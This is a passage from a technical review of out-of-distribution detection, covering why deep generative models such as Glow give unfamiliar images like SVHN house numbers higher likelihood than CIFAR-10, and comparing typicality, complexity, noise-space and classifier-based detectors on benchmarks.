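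With thousands of dimensions, the determinant would normally take too long to compute. Glow, the flow in many of the experiments below, avoids this by using coupling layers. Each layer copies half of its input unchanged and uses those values to compute how to scale and shift the other half. The layer's volume term is then the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

Training a generative model maximises the average log-likelihood of the normal data. Total probability must stay at one, so raising the density around normal data lowers it elsewhere, and unfamiliar inputs seem the obvious place for it to fall. Flagging low-likelihood inputs as anomalies needs no labels and matches Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly as a point of low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher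 Bishop and test whether it works with modern networks.

### House numbers and photographs

They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. Images in both sets consist of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). They ran a similar test with FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

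| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The house numbers need 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than the CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 dimensions this adds up to about 3,300 bits, so their density is typically higher by a factor of around 2³³⁰⁰. The likelihoods are higher across the whole SVHN set, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) later obtained an AUROC of 0.083 for the same pair with their own Glow. This means that a random house number scored as more normal than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 92% of the time.

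Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with Glow models trained on ImageNet or on the celebrity portraits of CelebA. The reversal occurs in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood. Stopping training early would not have prevented the reversal, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged.

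### Less variance, higher likelihood

The volume term can't be the only reason Glow, when trained on CIFAR-10, assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. In the original model, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was higher and outweighed it. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, and house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

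This simpler version made a mathematical analysis possible. If a model's log density is a downward-opening parabola, log p(x) = c − (x − μ)²/(2σ²), then a dataset with mean μ and variance v has an average log-likelihood of c − v/(2σ²). A dataset with the same mean but a smaller variance therefore scores higher, whatever it contains.

CIFAR-10 and SVHN fit this description. Their average pixel values are similar, but SVHN varies less. The variances for the three colours, each summed over all 1,024 pixels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log density by a quadratic around the shared mean, and found that SVHN's average log-likelihood should exceed CIFAR-10's by about

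(1/2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²),

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian and the α's depend on the trained weights. Squares can't be negative, so the approximation predicts the wrong ranking for practically any weights. That would explain why averaging five models didn't help. As they put it, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

The analysis also correctly predicts that moving an image's pixel values towards mid-grey raises its likelihood. But the analysis is a crude approximation around one point, and its formula applies only to the constant-volume flow. It also takes the shape of the learned density as given, so it doesn't establish whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would have the same shape.

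### The most likely point may never occur

One proposed explanation is that even a perfect model would rank some unfamiliar inputs too high, because in high-dimensional data the points with the highest density are not those that usually occur.

Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. The distance is therefore close to √3072, or about 55.4, and it varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The log density at a point z is

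log p(z) = −(3072/2) log 2π − |z|²/2.

At the centre the last term is zero, while at a distance of 55.4 it is −3072/2, so the log density is 1,536 nats higher at the centre (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Yet in practice samples never land near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷².

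The shell where nearly all samples fall is an example of a typical set, the set of inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the distribution's average. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would treat the centre of the Gaussian as the most normal point.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that something similar happens with images. Their main evidence is that a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high likelihood to images of house numbers but never generates anything that looks like one. Likewise, a model trained on FashionMNIST gave a completely black image the highest density of any input they tried, though it never generates black images.

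### Simple images score higher

Serrà and colleagues noticed that the images with the highest likelihoods were also the simplest. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour and the lowest to random noise. To test whether simplicity was responsible, they took noise images and replaced each block of pixels with its average colour. As they increased the block width from 1 pixel to 32, the likelihood rose steadily.

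They then measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so compressed size alone could predict most of the variation in log-likelihood. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the pattern in rectified flows, newer models that turn noise into images through a continuous motion, and cites earlier research that found it in diffusion models.

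Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the pattern in terms of entropy, which measures how varied the inputs from a source are. If inputs come from a source Q and a model gives them the density p, their average log-likelihood is

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. The KL term lowers the likelihood of sources that differ from the model, which is what a detector needs. The entropy term lowers the likelihood of varied sources, even if they are normal.

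Suppose 1% of normal images are blank and the other 99% are spread evenly over 9,900 photographs. A perfect model gives the blank image a probability of 1% and each photograph 0.01%. If a camera breaks and sends only blank images, their KL divergence from the model is log 100, or 4.6 nats, and their entropy is zero, so their average log-likelihood is −4.6. Normal images have a KL divergence of zero but an entropy of about 9.2 nats, so their average log-likelihood is about −9.2. The broken camera's images are therefore far more likely under the model, on average, than normal ones.

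### Is the model at fault?

The blank image in that example is a legitimate normal image, but it is less clear that the source of CIFAR-10 could ever produce a house number. If it could not, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, whatever the difference in entropy. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) therefore blame errors in the estimated density and challenge the idea that relevant anomalies lie in high-density regions of the normal data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem.

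*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), by contrast, argues that a failed likelihood test is not clear proof of a bad model, because its generalised version of the typical-set test worked well in the usual experiments. That is fair, but the test could also work on a model with errors, so its success doesn't show that the model has none.

If the density is wrong, the error does not seem to be random. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the failures to training that selects one set of parameters when many others would fit the data. But separately trained models tend to make the same error. Averaging five Glows failed, and so did a later attempt with five newer flows trained on CIFAR-10. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) subtracted the variance of the flows' log-likelihoods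 from the mean, to penalise inputs on which the log-likelihoods differed. The AUROC against SVHN was only 0.332. The variance was about as large for familiar images as for unfamiliar ones.

The error more plausibly comes from how these networks process images. Natural images share many low-level features. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) discusses earlier research which found that flows learn these local correlations and largely miss what the image shows. A smooth picture of a house number fits these correlations better than a detailed photograph of a frog does.

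The explanations are therefore compatible. Simple images have lower entropy, which raises their average log-likelihood, and the KL penalty for house numbers is too small to cancel this advantage when a model has learned mostly low-level features. Nobody has measured the two contributions separately, partly because entropy is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data.

### Three corrections and their failures

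The typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high. Nalisnick and colleagues apply it to a batch of M inputs at a time, and flag the batch if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε.

The entropy H is estimated as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set ε, many batches of size M are drawn from held-back normal data, and ε is a value that 99% of these batches stay below.

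With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten. It falsely flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. The test fails when an unfamiliar source has the same average likelihood as the normal data. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave the printed characters of notMNIST almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of notMNIST batches of 25. Larger batches don't always help much, as the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images.

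A likelihood ratio uses a second model as a reference. The score is log p(x) − log r(x), where r is a background model meant to capture what all images have in common, and a low score suggests an anomaly. In one early version, which Serrà and colleagues describe, the background model trains on randomly altered copies of the normal images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why this can work. On average over a source Q, the entropy H(Q) appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

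−KL(Q ‖ p) + KL(Q ‖ r).

But the second term, KL(Q ‖ r), is large when the background model fits the anomalies much worse than it fits the normal data, and this makes the anomalies look normal. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested a likelihood ratio with another flow, ResFlow. With CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as unfamiliar, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.851. With MNIST as normal and FashionMNIST as unfamiliar, it lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.087.

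Serrà and colleagues' own correction replaces the background model with an ordinary compression program. If L(x) is the compressed size of an image in bits per dimension, the anomaly score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/n − L(x).

Suppose a normal photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. Likelihood alone ranks the house number as more normal. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives corrected scores of −1.0 for the photograph and −0.2 for the house number, which now ranks as more anomalous. With Glow, this correction raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The improvement for CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, was smaller, from 0.582 to 0.736.

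The correction works only if the model beats the compressor by a wider margin on normal images than on unfamiliar ones. Bomatter and colleagues found that this often isn't so. They scored individual images with several methods, using the same flow for each training set, and obtained these AUROCs (the last column is their own method, described below):

| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | Noise-space test |
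|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

When CelebA was the normal data, the complexity correction did worse than the uncorrected likelihood. Kim and Yoon, however, got 0.800 with a complexity-based score for CelebA against SVHN. They used a different flow, so a correction that works with one model may fail with another. The typicality test can also misrank some images even when its AUROC is good. CIFAR-10 includes some very simple pictures with plain backgrounds, and because their likelihood is unusually high, the test ranks them as more anomalous than any SVHN house number.

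### Raising the entropy of unfamiliar images

If SVHN house-number images receive higher likelihoods because they have low entropy, adding noise to them should remove that advantage. Kim and Yoon tested this with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. As they added more Gaussian noise to SVHN images, the AUROC rose from near zero to about 1. This supports the entropy explanation, though not conclusively, because noise also makes the images less like the training data.

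A real detector has no labels showing which images are unfamiliar, so Kim and Yoon use a second network, already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, to set how much noise each image gets. The network turns each normal training image into a list of features, which the detector stores. The detector then compares a new image's features with the stored lists and takes the highest similarity, λ, where 1 is a perfect match. It adds noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, with α usually set to 0.4, and computes the flow's likelihood for the noisy image.

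On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992, but the flow contributed little to the improvement. Using λ alone as the score gave 0.995, and λ alone did at least as well as the full method on nine of the ten pairs tested. Another version gave the flow only noise instead of the image, with the amount again set by λ, and scored 0.994. In effect, the second network detects the unfamiliar inputs by setting λ, and the flow measures the resulting amount of noise.

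Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat λ alone on these benchmarks. They also tried replacing λ with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.76. Adding the flow raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, SVHN was the normal data in all of these cases, and the flow's plain likelihood already scored over 0.99 in each.

### Why tables rarely show the problem

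Records of card payments, sensor readings and medical measurements usually come as tables, with far fewer numbers per example than an image. Kim and colleagues compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection tasks. They trained each detector on half of the normal rows. The flow's plain likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the next-best method had 0.836. They chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on the same datasets, so all the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

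The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5 there, which suggests that the dataset is hard for detectors in general. For this reason, Kim and colleagues count a low score as the likelihood paradox only if most other detectors do clearly better. None of the 47 datasets met that test. The largest AUROC lead another detector had over the flow on any dataset was 0.166.

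Kim and colleagues give two reasons. One is that most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns. If normal data have more entropy per dimension than anomalies, the anomalies gain a likelihood advantage that can grow with the number of dimensions. To test this, they split images into independent components and kept only some. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. That is still worse than chance, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

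The other reason is that columns in a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of independent directions in which each dataset varies and divided it by the number of values per example. The ratio was at most 2% for four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but 39% to 81% for the four tables listed with them. A flow trained on a table therefore has fewer local patterns to learn at the expense of everything else. Image features from pretrained networks should also be less affected than raw pixels. The flow beat six other neural detectors on nine of ten sets of image and text features.

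A simpler reason may also be that anomalies in these tables tend to be more spread out than the normal rows. The variance analysis predicts that likelihood will rank such anomalies correctly. Likelihood could still misrank anomalies that cluster tightly in the middle of the normal data.

### Testing the noise inside a flow

Likelihood reduces an image to one number and discards most of what the flow has computed. For example, suppose a flow turns an image into a list z of 3,072 values, all exactly 1. The list is √3072 from the centre, the same distance as a typical sample, so it has the same Gaussian density as one, even though it is clearly not random noise.

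Bomatter and colleagues base their detector on this observation. They use a continuous flow, which moves an image step by step back towards the noise that would generate it. If the image is normal and the flow is accurate, the result should look like 3,072 independent draws from a bell curve, which is enough to run a statistical test on a single image.

The detector runs two tests. The Anderson–Darling test checks whether the values follow a bell curve, so it would catch the list of ones. It would miss a list that had the right values in sorted order, so the second test checks for patterns in their order. It computes the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the list varies at each frequency, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for pure noise and higher for regular patterns. The detector converts both results into percentiles using held-back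 normal images and takes the larger as the anomaly score.

In the table above, this method had the best AUROC on five of the six pairs. The exception was SVHN against CelebA, where every method except the complexity correction scored at least 0.995. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood and 0.69 for typicality. It was weakest on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64).

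Large areas of plain background are a problem for this detector too. The flow fails to turn them into proper noise, even in normal CIFAR-10 photographs, so the first test wrongly flags some of these photographs. A list of numbers can also be non-random in many ways that neither test would detect, which may be why CIFAR-10 against CelebA remains hard, at 0.671.

### Single inputs and batches

Likelihood ratios, the complexity correction, Kim and Yoon's noise method and the noise-space test all score one input at a time. The typicality test can too, but it is much more reliable with a batch, because the average of M log-likelihoods varies less than a single one, by a factor of √M if the inputs are independent. In the broken camera example, one blank image doesn't show that the camera is broken, since 1% of normal images are blank, but the chance of ten in a row from a working camera is 1 in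 10²⁰.

A batch test assumes that all the inputs come from the same source. It is suited to detecting a broken camera or a change of scanner at a hospital, but not card fraud, where one bad payment among thousands of good ones barely changes the average.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present a batch test for probabilistic circuits, a different kind of generative model. A probabilistic circuit starts with simple distributions over single variables and combines them by multiplication and weighted averaging. Every node in the circuit is a distribution over some of the variables. The test records the likelihood at many nodes, averages each one over the batch and measures how far these averages are from their expected values. The expected values and the threshold can be calculated from the circuit,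 so the test needs no held-back normal data.

In tests on five tabular datasets, with one class treated as normal and the others as unfamiliar, the method was almost useless on single rows, flagging 4.0% of unfamiliar rows and 3.7% of normal ones. It flagged 72% of unfamiliar batches of ten rows and 99% of unfamiliar batches of 100, compared with 35% and 61% for typicality. On single MNIST digits, shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, typicality was better, at 62% against the method's 42%. Bhumika K and colleagues also mention Membership Circuits, another 2026 method, which turns a trained circuit into a test for single inputs.

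Larger batches also make a model's own errors easier to detect, which can lead tests to flag normal data as anomalous. The target false positive rate was 5%. On real normal rows from the tables, the circuit test's false positive rate rose from 6.5% with batches of ten to 17.8% with batches of 1,000, and the typicality test's rose from 4.8% to 75.3%. Full-size MNIST digits are harder to model accurately, and the circuit test wrongly flagged 82% of normal batches of 1,000 digits.

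## How does a classifier flag inputs outside its classes?

Many systems already contain a classifier, and reading an anomaly score from it takes far less work than training a generative model. Although the classifier has learned only to tell its own classes apart, its outputs and inner-layer activations often look different when an input belongs to none of them. "Post-hoc" detectors use these differences without retraining the network.

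### Softmax and energy

Let f₁(x), …, f_K(x) be the raw outputs, or logits, that a classifier gives its K classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline takes the maximum softmax probability,

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)),

and flags the input if this is low. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the energy instead,

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)),

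and flag the input if this is high. Here is a case with three classes where the scores disagree:

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 1) | 0.881 | −10.13 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | −4.04 |

A photograph of a husky might show a classifier strong evidence for both "dog" and "wolf", while another input shows little evidence for any class, but most of it for one. The softmax score ranks the husky as the more anomalous of the two, and the energy score ranks them the other way round.

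Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit in the second row gives (14, 10, 10), which has the same softmax probabilities but an energy of −14.04. The scores are related by

log MSP(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x) + E(x).

Normal inputs tend to have a high top logit and a low energy. These partly cancel in the softmax probability, which therefore loses information. Liu and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

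With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, softmax also accepted 51% of OOD images across six test sets, while energy accepted 33%. Energy raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered AUROC on two of the six sets.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that energy aligns with the density of the inputs, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way. The classification loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so shifting all of an image's logits by the same amount changes its energy but not the loss. Some classes also get larger logits than others for reasons unrelated to the image. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, to remove this offset.

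A high second logit makes an input look more normal by lowering its energy, but less normal by lowering its maximum softmax probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the best score depends on the network. Softmax worked best on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3, and the largest logit alone on a Swin Transformer.

### Distances between features

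The layer before the logits turns each input into a list of features, h(x). The Mahalanobis method computes the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score is the distance to the closest class average,

M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where normal features vary a lot. Suppose one class is centred on (0, 0) and has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations 3 and 0.5. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at Euclidean distance 3 from the centre, but their scores are 9/9 = 1 and 9/0.25 = 36.

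The nearest-neighbour method stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new input's features to the k-th closest stored ones. It doesn't assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster, but it needs memory for all the stored features. Some architectures provide their own scores, such as the activations of a capsule network.

### Training on outliers

Instead of hoping that a classifier will be unsure about unfamiliar inputs, a developer can train it to be. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, collected auxiliary images from outside the normal classes and fine-tuned a classifier to give them equal probabilities for every class. If pₖ is the softmax probability of class k, y is the correct class of a normal image x, and x′ is an auxiliary outlier, the loss is

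L = E_normal[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_outliers[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)].

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives each of the K classes probability 1/K. With three classes, its minimum is log 3, or 1.10, and an outlier with logits (4, 0, 0) contributes 2.70. The weight λ was 0.5 for images.

Using varied photographs from the web as outliers raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978. The outliers didn't have to look like the test anomalies. Fine-tuning a house-number classifier with the same kind of photographs raised its AUROC for flagging emojis from 0.964 to 0.998.

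Outlier exposure assumes that future anomalies will differ from normal data in some of the same ways as the auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found several cases where this assumption failed. A network trained on outliers made by adding noise to normal images learned to recognise that noise and little else. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Variety mattered more than quantity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from 10 outlier classes to 30 raised the average AUPR from 0.785 to 0.851, and 50,000 varied images worked almost as well as the full web collection.

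Liu and colleagues fine-tune the energy directly, keeping it low for normal images and high for outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a two-way classifier that separates the normal training data from the training outliers. Given equal numbers of each, such a classifier would estimate the probability that an input is normal as

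p_normal(x) / (p_normal(x) + p_outlier(x)).

An anomaly unlike anything in either set could have a tiny density under both. If its normal density were ten times its outlier density, the classifier would still assign it a 91% probability of being normal.

The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* tests this assumption by using training outliers whose classes don't appear in the test sets. It divides the test sets into near-OOD, which resemble the normal data, and far-OOD, which don't. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883, though one of the near-OOD test sets came from the same image collection as the outliers. On far-OOD images, outlier exposure reached 0.814, below the 0.824 of the nearest-neighbour method, which used no outliers.

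Outlier exposure may also reduce a classifier's accuracy on its own classes. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without it, then tested them on damaged images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these covariate-shifted images by more than 10%, perhaps because a network that learns to be unsure about unfamiliar images also becomes unsure about blurred images of classes it knows.

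### Uncertain, unusual or out-of-distribution?

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that softmax and energy scores measure uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, and that feature distances measure how unusual its features are. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, which is what the user wants to know.

A ResNet-18 network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis method detected dogs with an AUROC of just 0.537. Separating cats from aeroplanes doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the network could perform well without learning one. Confidence can fail in the same way. A smaller network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled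 real trucks.

A classifier can also have low confidence on normal inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, so a good classifier should be less confident about them. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the normal data, the AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, was only about 0.6. In a wider test of 14 networks on three OOD datasets, softmax thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images.

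Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, provide separate evidence about what softmax measures. They split normal ImageNet images into those a network classified correctly and those it got wrong, and measured how well each score separated the groups. They averaged the AUROCs over 56 networks and four kinds of OOD data:

| Score | Correct vs OOD | Misclassified vs OOD | Correct vs misclassified |
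|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Softmax is much worse at distinguishing OOD images from misclassified normal images than from correctly classified ones, as one would expect of a measure of class uncertainty. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from many layers with those of the training images, can't distinguish correctly classified images from misclassified ones at all, but it separates OOD images from both groups equally well. The complaint about class uncertainty therefore applies strongly to softmax but much less to feature-based methods.

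Li and colleagues criticize those methods for a different reason. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both normal and OOD images, information that no real detector has. The oracle still misclassified some held-out images. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

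Detectors also did much worse than the oracle. Restricting the Mahalanobis method to the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the method worse at detecting other OOD images, so a developer who doesn't know which anomalies to expect can't know which directions to keep.

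Training several networks and flagging inputs on which they disagree doesn't solve the problem either. As the amount of normal data grows, fewer parameter settings fit it, so the networks disagree less on all inputs, even though unfamiliar ones are just as likely to turn up. Li and colleagues tested an approximate version of this method in an experiment with three classes, and detection got worse as they added normal training data.

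### When a better model detects worse

A model that fits the normal data better doesn't always detect out-of-distribution inputs better, even when it models features instead of pixels. The Mahalanobis method in effect models the features as a Gaussian mixture, a density with one bell-shaped cluster per class. Li and colleagues fitted this mixture to a ResNet-50's features for ImageNet, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all features as unrelated and equally variable. The mixture fitted normal data worse with each step, yet its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

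The two-feature example above suggests why. An anomaly at (6, 0) gets a Mahalanobis score of 36/9 = 4, the same as a fairly ordinary input at (0, 1). If the identity matrix replaces the covariance, the scores are 36 and 1. When anomalies differ from normal data mainly in directions where normal data vary a lot, an accurate covariance shrinks the difference. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found the same effect in another detector.

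Li and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it flags values far from 0 on either side. A model centred far to the left fits the normal data very poorly but gives 0.921, because it ranks larger values as more anomalous, which is the best possible rule here.

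However, choosing the bad model requires knowing where the anomalies are. If they were centred on −2 instead, the bad model's AUROC would drop to 0.079, while the perfect model would still score 0.855. The example proves that the best density isn't always the best detector, but it gives no reason to prefer a worse density when the anomalies are unknown.

Their last test used a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. This type of image generator turns noise into pictures step by step. They added noise to each image and used the network's error in removing the noise as the anomaly score. The score detected iNaturalist's nature photographs reasonably well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. The network often restored noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them, much as an autoencoder can reproduce an anomaly.

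These results reflect Bayes' rule, by which the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). A density model estimates only the denominator, so any detector trained on normal data alone must assume something about the numerator, even if its designers don't state the assumption.

### How well do the scores work anyway?

A score can be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity, as long as the two usually go together. How often they do is a question for benchmarks. These AUROCs from *OpenOOD v1.5* are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard version with 1,000 classes:

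| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |

ASH removes many of the network's weaker activations and rescales the rest before computing the energy. It is the best method here on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Far-OOD images are easier to detect throughout, but for ImageNet this is partly because the benchmark sorted the test sets into near and far by how difficult they were to detect.

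All these classifiers had roughly equal numbers of training images per class. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made those numbers unequal, and softmax's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.859 to 0.723.

Krumpl and colleagues (2026) show that a ranking like this also depends on how the classifier was trained. They ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. Even SCALE, which had the best average rank, came only about fifth on a typical network. How well a detector suited a particular network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of detector or the choice of network alone.

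More accurate classifiers weren't reliably better at detection. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Some modern training methods blend pairs of images, which makes the top logits of normal and OOD images more alike. Such training also changes the activation patterns that ASH and SCALE depend on. Krumpl and colleagues therefore suggest nearest neighbours or GRAM for heavily customised networks.

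Benchmarks can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran tested one on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class, and got an AUROC of 0.326. Both the network and the detector had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as normal. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911.

With that mistake corrected, Balachandran still found a gap like the one between oracle and detector. In 19 tests across seven datasets, a linear classifier given labels for which inputs were OOD separated them with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained on normal data alone matched it. The network contained the information needed to separate the inputs, but the detectors had no means of identifying which part of it to use.

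It is less certain whether these scores are useful outside everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) points out that researchers developed and tuned most of the methods on CIFAR and ImageNet.

### Larger models and words for other things

A network trained on a wider range of images should have more features that separate new classes from old ones. DINOv2 is a family of networks trained on large collections of unlabeled images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a simple classifier on top of DINOv2's features detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet.

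Li and colleagues found the same trend. With a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images, while the largest DINOv2 model accepted 56%. Even the oracle had an error of over 5% with the largest model's features, and real detectors did much worse.

Some of the benefit of pretraining comes from having already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes. ImageNet-OOD draws its images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Such pretraining helps a user whose anomalies are common objects on the web, but the result is little evidence that it helps detect kinds of anomaly no one has seen before.

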